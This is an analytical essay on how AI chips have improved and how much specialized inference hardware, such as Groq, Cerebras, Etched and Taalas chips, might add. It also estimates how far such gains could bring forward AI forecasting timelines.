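| What the measure includes | Growth per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Better manufacturing only (Dally) | 10% | 2.5× |
| 16-bit arithmetic, matrix units separate (Rahman) | 36% | 22× |
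| 16-bit arithmetic with matrix units (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 62% | 125× |
| The same with sparsity (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 73% | 240× |
| Lowest-precision format available, with sparsity (Huang's law) | 138% | 6,000× |

Only part of the gap between 36% and 62% in the table comes from matrix units, because Rahman's trend covers several makers and types of chip. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimates the effect of matrix units more directly. Across 47 accelerators, switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units raised performance tenfold on top of the underlying trend.

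Speed per chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's most recent figure, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The same page says energy efficiency has grown roughly 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Dally's 1,250-fold gain in efficiency is faster, at about 80% a year, largely because it includes the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers.

For forecasts, performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

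Epoch AI measures performance here in TPP, a unit from US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Doubling speed by halving the bits leaves TPP unchanged, so the measure excludes most of the effect of number formats. Some of the effect remains for chips like the B300, whose speed more than doubles from 8 bits to 4. Its TPP is 56% higher at 4 bits than at 8, based on figures in Del Sozzo and colleagues.

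Peak arithmetic speed has also grown much faster than memory bandwidth, which Del Sozzo and colleagues find grew by only 23% a year. Each new GPU has therefore tended to need more operations per byte of data to reach its peak. Work that does few operations per byte, such as generating text for a few users, can't use some of the measured growth.

### How much further can number formats shrink?

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In the Singapore lecture, Dally explained how Nvidia made so few values workable. Suppose the weights in part of a network range from −0.8 to 0.8, but most are close to zero. Spreading 16 values evenly over that range leaves gaps of about 0.11. If the chip instead treats everything beyond ±0.2 as ±0.2, the gaps shrink to about 0.03. A few large weights are then badly wrong, but the many small ones are four times as precise, as if each had two more bits.

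Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, so an unusually large number reduces precision only within its own group. Each scale factor takes up 8 bits, which brings the average storage per number to 4.5 bits.

These methods overcame an apparent barrier. The Next Platform reported Dally's warning that simply going from 8 bits to 4 would make accuracy "drop precipitously". An older Next Platform article reported that he expected inference to move toward 4 bits but probably not much lower, and the main chips are now at 4 bits. The Taalas HC1 stores some weights in 3 bits, which reduces quality.

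Training in 4 bits is newer and harder to judge. Nvidia promotes its NVFP4 format as training with 16-bit precision at 4-bit speed. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared training recipes on medium-sized language models but leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. Other researchers have worked on a rival format, as in *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026). A developer who can serve users in 4 bits but must train in 8 gets only about half of a new chip's advertised speed in training, or less on a B300.

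Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubles speed, smaller number formats can add at most another factor of four, even if models could tolerate 1-bit numbers. Scale factors make the memory savings smaller still. With the same groups of 16, going from 4 bits to 2 would shrink each number from 4.5 bits to 2.5, a reduction of less than half. Epoch AI likewise concludes that developers have already captured most of the easy gains and have little or no room to go lower.

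Dally is more optimistic about overall efficiency, and in 2024 expected another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. An Nvidia research chip has reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's figure, while running at a very low voltage and using 4-bit numbers, with half the inputs zero. The chip measures 0.15 mm², and scaling it up would add many overheads that such a small chip avoids.

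### Counting the same gain twice

The historical trend in FLOP/s per dollar for AI chips already describes specialized chips. Epoch AI's hardware dataset covers more than 180 AI accelerators and contains no CPUs. The GPUs in it owe much of their performance growth to matrix units and smaller number formats, the same kinds of change a designer would make in an AI ASIC. Some people expect AI to get a large boost from moving from "general-purpose" GPUs to specialized chips, as Bitcoin mining did, but a forecaster who multiplied the trend by a bonus for specialization would count some of the same gains twice.

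At 49% a year, performance per dollar grows about fivefold in four years, so an AI chip released four years from now with five times today's performance per dollar would only keep up with the trend. A forecaster who multiplied the trend by another five because the chip was specialized would get 25× and count the same gain twice.

Some forecasts also include specialization explicitly. According to the series *Transformative AI and Compute*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines estimated that computing per dollar could improve 144-fold over about 20 years. Cotra multiplied 3× for better transistors, 6× for chip designs suited to deep learning, and three factors of 2 for the lower costs of a mature industry. The series also suggests that a chip built for a single AI architecture could bring gains of orders of magnitude. Adding those gains to Cotra's forecast without first removing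 the 6× would count at least some of them twice.

Adding a bonus for specialization makes sense when the baseline excludes gains from it. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts performance at 32 bits, so a forecaster who starts from it has to add the effect of smaller number formats separately. The same applies to a forecast that starts from transistor density alone.

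Peak FLOP/s also doesn't capture improvements in memory and networking that raise utilization. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based on peak speed would miss the remaining factor of about 1.8. However, that factor applies to one kind of inference and is weak evidence about training.

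Extending the past trend could also overestimate future progress, because it assumes that engineers will keep finding gains like those of the past decade, several of which can be made only once. Without the gains from number formats, complex instructions and sparsity, the improvement in Dally's figures between 2012 and 2024 is sixfold, or about 16% a year, and a third of those doublings came from putting two dies in one chip. Chips for narrower AI tasks may therefore have to deliver large gains just to maintain the past trend.

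## How much more can chips built for narrower AI tasks deliver?

The largest gains still available are in generating text, because a GPU generating text for a single user leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. Narrower chips already do this tens of times faster than GPUs. There is much less evidence that they make it cheaper to serve many users, and most of them only run inference.

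### Why generating text is slow

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch every weight in the model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits takes up 70 GB, and Nvidia's H100 can move 3.35 TB/s. For one user, the ceiling is therefore

3,350 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per token ≈ 48 tokens per second

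Fetching the weights takes 21 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes 0.07 milliseconds at the H100's peak of about 2 petaFLOP/s for dense 8-bit matrices. A chip with ten times as many FLOP/s and the same memory would generate tokens almost no faster.

Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, which can fetch each weight once and apply it to everyone's next token. On these figures, arithmetic would become the limit at about 300 users, but memory usually runs out first. Each user needs a "KV cache", a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip rereads for every new token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes up about 0.16 GB per 1,000 tokens at 8 bits. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves room for about 60 conversations of that length:

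| Users at once | Data read per step (GB) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 48 | 48 |
| 10 | 71.6 | 47 | 470 |
| 60 | 79.8 | 42 | 2,500 |

Total output rises more than 50-fold, while each user's speed falls by only about an eighth. Long sessions undo much of this gain because users share the model's weights but each needs a separate cache. An AI agent that has accumulated 100,000 tokens needs a 16 GB cache.

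Developers can also raise the single-user ceiling without a new chip. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. A mixture of experts also helps because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Reflection's Beam uses 23.4 billion per token, so the same bandwidth would allow about 140 tokens per second.

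### Keeping the model on the chip

GPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on separate chips beside the processor. Groq and Cerebras instead rely on SRAM, which is faster and built into the same silicon as the arithmetic units but takes up much more space per bit. By 3DTested's figures, the Groq 3 chip has about seven times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin GPU (150 TB/s versus 22 TB/s) but less than 1/500 of the capacity (512 MB versus 288 GB).

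Cerebras gets more SRAM onto one chip by making the chip out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of processors. Its WSE-3 of 2024 holds 44 GB. Dividing the size of a model by the memory on each chip gives the minimum number of chips, before any allowance for KV caches:

| Model | Rubin GPUs | Cerebras wafers | Groq 3 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters at 8 bits (70 GB) | 1 | 2 | 140 |
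| 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits (1,000 GB) | 4 | 23 | 2,000 |

Nvidia, which licensed Groq's technology, sells the chips in racks of 256, called Groq 3 LPX. The larger model would need eight racks.

When a model is spread over so many chips, they have to exchange partial results at every layer. If few users share the system, each message is small, and arranging a transfer can take longer than sending the data. According to Nvidia, Groq's design avoids this delay. Before the model runs, a compiler plans what every chip will calculate and send in each clock cycle, so the chips don't need to request or confirm transfers. They can start sending a result as soon as 320 bytes of it are ready.

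Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with an input of 100,000 tokens. The speed was almost the same with an input of 10,000 tokens. The test was independent, although the system was in one of Nvidia's data centres.

The result also shows that memory bandwidth is no longer the limit. If the test used one full rack, fetching all the weights at 16 bits would take under 2 microseconds, but each token took about 290 microseconds. Most of the remaining time presumably goes to communication and to calculations that must run in sequence. More bandwidth would barely help, so the rack's advertised 40,000 TB/s is a poor guide to its speed.

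The benchmark does not show how many users one rack can serve at that speed, which largely determines the cost per token. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that the racks were in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to offer them.

### Splitting the work between chips

Since reading a prompt needs mostly arithmetic and writing the answer needs mostly memory bandwidth, a company can use different chips for the two jobs. Nvidia lists three ways to combine Groq racks with racks of Rubin GPUs:

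- The GPUs read the prompt and pass the KV cache to the Groq chips, which write the whole answer.
- The GPUs keep the cache and handle attention, the step that looks back over earlier text. The Groq chips handle the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights. Data has to cross between the racks repeatedly for every token.
- The Groq chips run a small model that drafts tokens, and the GPUs check them with the large model.

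Nvidia claims that combining Groq chips with its Rubin GPUs delivers up to 35 times more inference per megawatt than its previous generation of GPU racks, according to a summary on daily.dev. The claim applies at 400 tokens per second for each user. This comparison favours the new system because a GPU rack can reach high speeds only by serving few users at once. Some of the gain also comes from replacing Blackwell GPUs with Rubin GPUs, not from the Groq chips.

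Google's newest TPUs show a much smaller benefit from splitting the work. In the earlier roofline calculation, TPU 8i wrote text for 100 users about a third faster than TPU 8t, while TPU 8t read prompts a quarter faster. If a service running on TPU 8t spends half its time reading and half writing, moving the writing to TPU 8i would reduce total chip time by about 12%. Google's two chips both use HBM and differ mainly in their balance of compute and memory bandwidth, whereas Groq's chip uses a different memory system.

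Splitting also adds a planning risk, since an operator has to buy the two kinds of chip in the right proportion. If users start sending longer prompts and asking for shorter answers, some of the chips that write answers will sit idle. Identical GPUs can switch between the two jobs.

### Etched and the transformer bet

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention. Etched's founders started the company in 2022, betting that transformers would dominate AI and that chips made for transformers would run them more efficiently. The company has since widened its aim to inference in general, according to Kleiner Perkins, one of its investors. Its systems also run "non-transformer designs", according to a press release in StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation*.

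A chip may gain little from being limited to transformers. Most of the work in a transformer is matrix multiplication, which GPUs already do with little instruction overhead, so large savings would have to come from something other than cutting that overhead.

Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) emphasizes voltage and memory. The company runs its arithmetic units at less than half the usual voltage. The energy needed to switch a transistor rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to about a quarter. Lower voltage also slows transistors, so a designer needs more silicon for the same work.

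*ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) shows the trade-off in server designs for mining Litecoin, a cryptocurrency whose mining uses a lot of on-chip memory. Lowering the logic voltage from 0.91 to 0.47 volts cut energy per hash by 55%, but hardware cost per unit of speed rose 4.2-fold. The energy saving fell short of the roughly three quarters expected from the voltage cut, partly because the memory stayed at 0.9 volts. The cheapest design overall, counting hardware, buildings and electricity, ran at 0.70 volts. Etched's approach will pay off best where power is scarce and silicon is comparatively cheap.

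Etched also claims to sustain more than 80% of peak FLOP/s on very large mixture-of-experts models, and says that rival chips often reach less than 50% because they slow down to avoid overheating. If both figures are right, Etched's utilization would be at least 1.6 times that of those rivals. To respond quickly, Etched's system combines HBM with SRAM that all its chips can share.

None of these claims comes with a published benchmark. Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) announced in August that the trading firm Jane Street had received the first rack and was pleased with early tests. Jane Street also led Etched's $700 million funding round. Its investment after testing the chip is some evidence the hardware works, but the firm has a stake in Etched's success and has released no measurements. Etched also reports more than $1 billion in customer contracts.

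### One model in silicon

Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip, so the chip never has to fetch them. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports the company's claim that its HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, using a tenth of the power. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) gives a speed advantage of about 48 times over Nvidia's GPUs and 8.5 times over Cerebras.

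These ratios compare speeds for one user. They imply that the GPUs produced only 230 to 350 tokens per second, which is plausible for a GPU serving one user. But an H200 serving 100 users, each with a 1,000-token conversation, could in theory produce about 33,000 tokens per second in total at 8 bits. The HC1's total output with many users could also be higher than its published single-user speed of 17,000 tokens per second. The figures therefore don't show that one HC1 could replace 73 GPUs, or even one busy GPU.

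The size of the model also affects the comparison, since a small model needs less work per token. Multiplying tokens per second by parameters roughly corrects for this:

| System | Model size | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens × parameters per second (trillions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 70 billion | 48 | 3.4 | Calculated ceiling |
| Cerebras | 8 billion | about 2,000 | 16 | Implied by the 8.5× comparison |
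| Groq 3 LPX | 31 billion | 3,431 | 106 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | 16,960 | 136 | Taalas |

On this measure, the HC1 is only about 30% ahead of Groq 3 LPX, but the HC1 is one chip drawing about 200 watts, while a full Groq rack has 256 chips. The measure is also unfair to Cerebras, because the fixed delays between steps take up a larger share of the time on a small model.

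Taalas's approach is harder to apply to large models. Its second chip, the HC2, is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 chips. Each would contain a different part of the model and so need its own design. Taalas keeps the cost down by changing only two layers of the chip for each design, but the chips would also have to exchange results quickly, as Groq's do.

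AMD plans to use Taalas chips alongside its GPUs rather than replace them. As of October, it expected to complete the purchase by the end of 2026, subject to regulatory approval.

### When a custom chip pays

A company that designs its own chip pays a large one-off cost for engineering, software tools and masks (the patterned plates used to print circuits), which it recovers through cheaper computation. Magaki and colleagues proposed a "two-for-two" rule, under which a custom chip is likely to save money if running the computation on existing hardware for a year costs at least twice the one-off cost, and the new chip at least halves the cost of that computation.

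The rule is one point on a curve. A chip that does the same work *x* times more cheaply saves a share of the old bill equal to 1 − 1/*x*. If the old bill is *r* times the one-off cost, the company breaks even when

*x* = *r* ÷ (*r* − 1)

The chip has to be 11 times better if the bill is only 1.1 times the one-off cost, but only 11% better if the bill is ten times that cost.

Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Moonwalk*, estimated the one-off cost of a neural network chip at $4.3 million on a 28 nm process and $8.6 million on a 16 nm process, in late-2016 prices. Masks alone accounted for $2.3 million and $5.7 million of those totals. The 16 nm chip did the same work for 60% less than the 28 nm chip, but the 28 nm chip was already about 400 times cheaper to use than the GPU in the comparison, so the newer process could save little more. On these figures, the extra $4.3 million would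 pay off only for a company that had been spending at least about $2.9 billion on GPUs for the same work.

The 400-fold lead is out of date because it was measured against the K20X, a GPU with no matrix units. A specialized chip has a much smaller advantage over today's GPUs, so it is less able to make up for older transistors. Etched and Groq both use 4 nm processes. Taalas's HC1, which removes more of the work a GPU does, uses an older 6 nm process.

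Design costs have also risen a lot. Etched says it raised $800 million in the four financings it disclosed before shipping a rack, though that money also paid for factories and a data centre. If a project costs $800 million and delivers a third more computation per dollar (*x* = 1.33), it breaks even when the company would otherwise have spent about $3.2 billion on computing. The largest AI companies spend much more than that, so they can profit from chips that are only slightly better for their own work. A company's decision to build an ASIC is therefore weak evidence of a large gain.

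Time matters as much as volume, because rival chips keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar rises by 49% a year. Suppose a new chip would be twice as cost-effective as today's GPUs but takes 18 months to reach customers. At that rate, the GPUs on sale by then will be 1.8 times as cost-effective as today's, and the new chip will be only 10% better than them. After three years, it will be well behind the GPUs on sale.

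A chip built for one model also has to earn back its cost before people stop using that model. Magaki and colleagues assumed that ASICs would last 1.5 years and GPUs three. If a company replaces its model every year but can use a GPU for four years, the single-model chip has to do four times as much work per dollar of hardware each year to match the GPU, ignoring any savings on electricity. Taalas's claimed two-month turnaround is therefore essential to its business. SiliconANGLE describes the two months as the time to tape-out, when the design goes to the factory. If so, manufacturing would take additional time. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when Taalas unveiled the HC1.

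Some models stay in use for years, especially small ones that do routine jobs such as sorting messages or transcribing speech. The case for fixed silicon is strongest for these models and weakest for frontier models, which their owners replace often.

### The hardware lottery

Specialization can also affect the kinds of AI that researchers develop. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Researchers had worked out much of the theory of deep neural networks by the late 1980s, but CPUs ran them too slowly. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

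Hooker warns that chips made for today's networks make it more expensive to try anything else. Suppose new hardware runs transformers ten times faster but doesn't speed up a rival architecture. The rival would then need to be ten times more efficient to compete on cost. Hooker's examples include capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition whose operations run poorly on existing accelerators. Specialization could therefore speed up progress with current architectures while delaying the discovery of better ones.

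The argument is hard to test, because nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done with suitable hardware. It applies more strongly to matrix multiplication than to transformers, because many proposed replacements for the transformer also consist largely of matrix multiplications and so run reasonably well on GPUs and TPUs. Etched's move away from building only for transformers suggests that chip companies see the danger of committing too early. Inference-only chips also constrain research less, since researchers can still train new kinds of models on GPUs. The pressure would come later, when a company compared running costs to decide which model to sell.

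### Can AI shorten the design cycle?

If AI made chip design much faster and cheaper, narrow chips would be worth building for smaller markets and shorter-lived models. Nvidia already uses AI for parts of the job. At the company's GTC conference in 2026, Dally described how it moves its standard cells, the small circuits that engineers combine into a chip, to a new manufacturing process. This used to take eight people about ten months. A tool called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, and Dally said its designs match or beat human ones in size, power and speed. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects AI to shorten the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks.

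Dean's figure is a forecast. Nvidia's example is a real saving on one well-defined task, but the full cycle won't necessarily shrink by ten months, because other teams work in parallel and engineers also have to choose an architecture, write and check the logic, and test the finished chip.

Researchers have disagreed about how well an earlier chip-design tool works. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported that its system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Google has used it on several generations of TPU. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego, found in its own tests that older optimization methods and commercial software generally did better. Google replied that the group had skipped the system's pre-training and given it too little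 computing power. Mirhoseini and Goldie have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million to automate the entire design process but has not yet shown that it can.

Faster design also leaves some costs unchanged. *Moonwalk* estimated that masks made up two thirds of the one-off cost of the 16 nm neural network chip, so eliminating engineering costs would have saved at most a third. Labour probably makes up a larger share of the cost of a large modern processor; Etched has more than 400 engineers. Manufacturing still takes months, however quickly the design is finished.

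Even so, a shorter cycle could matter a great deal. If the 18-month project in the earlier example took six months, including manufacturing, GPUs would improve by only 22% in that time. A design twice as cost-effective as today's GPUs would then reach the market with a lead of about 64% instead of 10%. But GPU makers can use the same tools, and Nvidia already does. If AI also makes GPUs improve faster, makers of narrower chips will keep less of that lead.

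## How much could specialization bring forward AI timelines?

If computing power and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, a sudden tenfold gain from specialized chips would bring AI milestones forward by about nine months. The effect would be larger if the chips also sped up AI research, and smaller if they could only run trained models. Most published forecasts either include specialized chips in a general hardware trend or treat them as a minor addition.

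### What a one-off gain is worth

Suppose an AI milestone requires *M* times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows *g*-fold each year. Developers reach the milestone after *t* years, when *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *M*. Taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln *M* ÷ ln *g*

Now suppose a new kind of chip makes all AI compute *k* times as productive. Ordinary growth then has to supply only *M* ÷ *k*, so the milestone arrives earlier by

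years saved = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

The saving doesn't depend on *M*, so it is the same for a milestone five years away as for one 30 years away.

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a tenfold gain from specialization would bring AI timelines forward by ln 10 ÷ ln 3.3 = 1.9 years if algorithms did not improve. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. Effective compute then grows about 20-fold a year, and the same gain would bring timelines forward by ln 10 ÷ ln 20 = 0.77 years, or about nine months.

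| One-off gain (*k*) | Months saved, compute growth only | Months saved, with sixfold algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33× | 3 | 1 |
| 2× | 7 | 3 |
| 10× | 23 | 9 |
| 1,000× | 69 | 28 |

The gain in the last row is about as large as the one Bitcoin miners got by switching from CPUs to ASICs, and even that would bring AI timelines forward by less than two and a half years.

Ho and colleagues combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. On that scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The nine months of progress from a tenfold gain in hardware would be roughly three quarters of that gap.

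The time saved doesn't depend much on how fast compute grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives two other growth rates: the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold gain from specialization saves ten months at the lower rate and eight at the higher.

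The rate of algorithmic progress is harder to estimate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at about 3.5-fold a year, which would make a tenfold hardware gain worth 11 months. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those factors multiply, progress was only about 1.9-fold a year, and a tenfold hardware gain would be worth 15 months. But their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model uses, and some improvements may help more at larger scale.

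### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every chip improves at once. Waiting for old chips to be replaced would cause only a short delay, because chips less than a year old make up about 70% of a fleet that grows 3.3-fold a year. If every chip sold from now on did ten times the expected work, the fleet would do 7.3 times as much as on the old trend after one year, and 9.2 times as much after two. A partial switch would reduce the gain more than this delay. If the new chips replaced only a fifth of the expected capacity, the average gain would be 2.8×, bringing timelines forward by four months.

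The gain also has to come on top of the existing trend, to avoid the double counting described earlier, and it has to arrive before the milestone would otherwise be reached. For example, a chip that reaches data centres in 2029 can't bring forward a milestone that developers reach in 2028.

A third assumption is that growth stays constant. Epoch AI argues that it may slow, because investors prefer to raise spending in steps and larger projects take longer to build. Slower growth would mean that a one-off gain saves more time. If compute doubled and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a tenfold gain would save 15 months.

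Lasting changes in the growth rate work differently because they compound. Suppose the performance that a dollar buys doubled every year instead of growing by 49%, and everything else stayed the same. Effective compute would then grow about 27-fold a year instead of 20-fold, and the wait for any milestone would shrink by 9%. This would take 11 months off a ten-year wait but only three months off a three-year wait. The faster trend would take almost eight years to build a tenfold lead.

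That calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* links the two in a model where halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's "time horizon" (the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people). If the same rule holds for faster growth, the extra chip progress in the example would shorten a ten-year wait by two years.

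### How forecasters have treated specialized chips

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, often called "biological anchors", estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone could afford it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the report's median date as 2050. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years until it had improved a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. The hardware trend included specialization through the sixfold gain from chip design mentioned earlier.

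At those rates, excluding growth in spending, effective compute would less than double each year, so an unexpected tenfold gain in hardware would have saved about four years. The same gain would save much less time now because everything else is improving faster.

In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim thought that specialization could add to the trend. In 2021, Heim believed the field had not yet seen "the ASICs" of AI, but might if developers settled on one architecture. Heim recommended watching for this but didn't give a date or probability.

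Tom Davidson's takeoff model and *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, add a feedback loop. Both divide AI research into many tasks, across hardware and software, and estimate how quickly AI takes them over. As described, neither model has a separate term for specialized chips. A better chip would count as a result of hardware research, or as more FLOP per dollar.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, projects that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. About 1.35-fold would come from more efficient chips, continuing the past trend, and 1.65-fold from making more chips. The forecast also includes a small bonus for new inference chips that AI would help design. With this bonus, the average chip made in 2027 would have 2.4 times the H100's performance for its size, up from 2.2 times. If the extra 9% applied to all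 compute, it would bring a milestone forward by about 11 days.

But Dean measured this bonus in arithmetic performance, and inference chips gain more in memory bandwidth. The same forecast includes a hypothetical inference chip for 2027 with 720 TB/s of memory bandwidth for $600,000, and an Nvidia GPU with 19.2 TB/s for $100,000. The inference chip would provide about six times as much bandwidth per dollar. Some of that advantage presumably comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, which a company can do by designing its own chips.

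The group has since changed its dates several times, mainly because of evidence about software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought forward their forecasts of when AI could replace a company's software engineers, citing faster progress on coding tasks (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their model takes the growth of compute as an input and doesn't include the possibility that AI will speed up hardware research. Halstead partly corrects for this by limiting how long some simulations take to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

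The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They were responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. If the new date is right, only chips already in production or close to it can affect the timeline, because a new design typically takes more than a year to reach customers.

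### Which shortage sets the size of the gain?

A chip can be ten times better per dollar but only twice as good per watt, so *k* should be the gain per unit of whichever resource the developer is short of.

When buyers can get all the chips and electricity they can pay for, performance per dollar determines how much compute they get. Dean estimated that Google spent about $22,000 for each H100-equivalent it added in 2024, while Microsoft and xAI, which bought almost entirely from Nvidia, spent $37,000 to $39,000. Dean attributed the difference to Google's TPUs. A 1.7× gain in performance per dollar across the industry would bring AI timelines forward by about two months, but other companies would get the full gain only if they could design chips as cheaply as Google does.

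A developer with a fixed supply of electricity should want chips that do more work per watt, even if they cost more. Dean expected Nvidia's 2027 GPUs to do only 1.8 times as much work per watt as the H100, counting the whole data centre, so a more efficient design could improve on the trend. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. It also reports that OpenAI's internal forecasts show the company's capacity rising from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. If chips did twice as much work per watt, the same sites would provide twice the compute.

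**Packaging and memory.** Factories have to join each GPU to its stacks of HBM in a single package. In April 2025, Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year. Silicon wafers looked plentiful, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. While packaging and HBM are the limit, chips without HBM, like those from Groq, Cerebras and Taalas, could be made in addition to GPUs rather than in place of them. But Dean expected wafers to become the limit after 2027, slowing growth to about 1.25-fold a year. Chips that rely on SRAM, which takes up a lot of silicon, would then compete with GPUs for wafers.

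Relieving one shortage often leaves compute limited by another. Suppose a region has enough power for only half the chips that factories could supply. A chip that used a tenth of the energy would only double the region's compute, because chip production would then be the limit. The tenfold gain in efficiency would have a *k* of 2.

### Cheaper answers, faster answers and larger training runs

The narrowest chips can only run models, so their effect depends on how much of a company's compute goes to inference. Dean made a rough guess at how a leading AI company would divide its compute:

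| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the 2026 column, generating data, running AI researchers, serving customers and monitoring together use 54% of the company's resources. If new chips could do that work with a tenth as much, the company would need only 51% of its resources for its present work, so it could do 1.9 times as much of everything. This would save less than three months.

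This could understate the benefit, because some training also involves generating text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Dean expected 60% of the compute for training runs in 2026 to go to post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. If all of that were text generation, the overall gain would be 3.4×, worth about five months. A chip with permanent weights, like the Taalas HC1, couldn't help, because the model's weights change throughout training.

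**Cheaper inference** lets a company run more AI workers at once. This speeds up research when many tasks can run in parallel, such as writing code for separate experiments or searching for bugs. The benefit shrinks once there are more ideas than chips to test them on. That is why Dean kept the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6% in late 2027 while raising the share for experiments to 35%. Many experiments involve training small models, which inference-only chips can't do, but cheaper inference would still free money and power for other chips.

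**Faster answers** help with work that has to happen in sequence. Dean calculated that 1,000 of the hypothetical inference chips could run either 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by a factor of about 15. A problem that needs a million tokens of continuous reasoning would take 12 minutes instead of about six hours.

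Chips designed for speed could reduce this trade-off. Their value depends on how much of the research cycle is spent on model reasoning. Suppose a project alternates between six hours of reasoning and six hours of running an experiment. Making the reasoning 30 times faster cuts the cycle from 12 hours to 6.2, and no further increase in reasoning speed could bring it below six.

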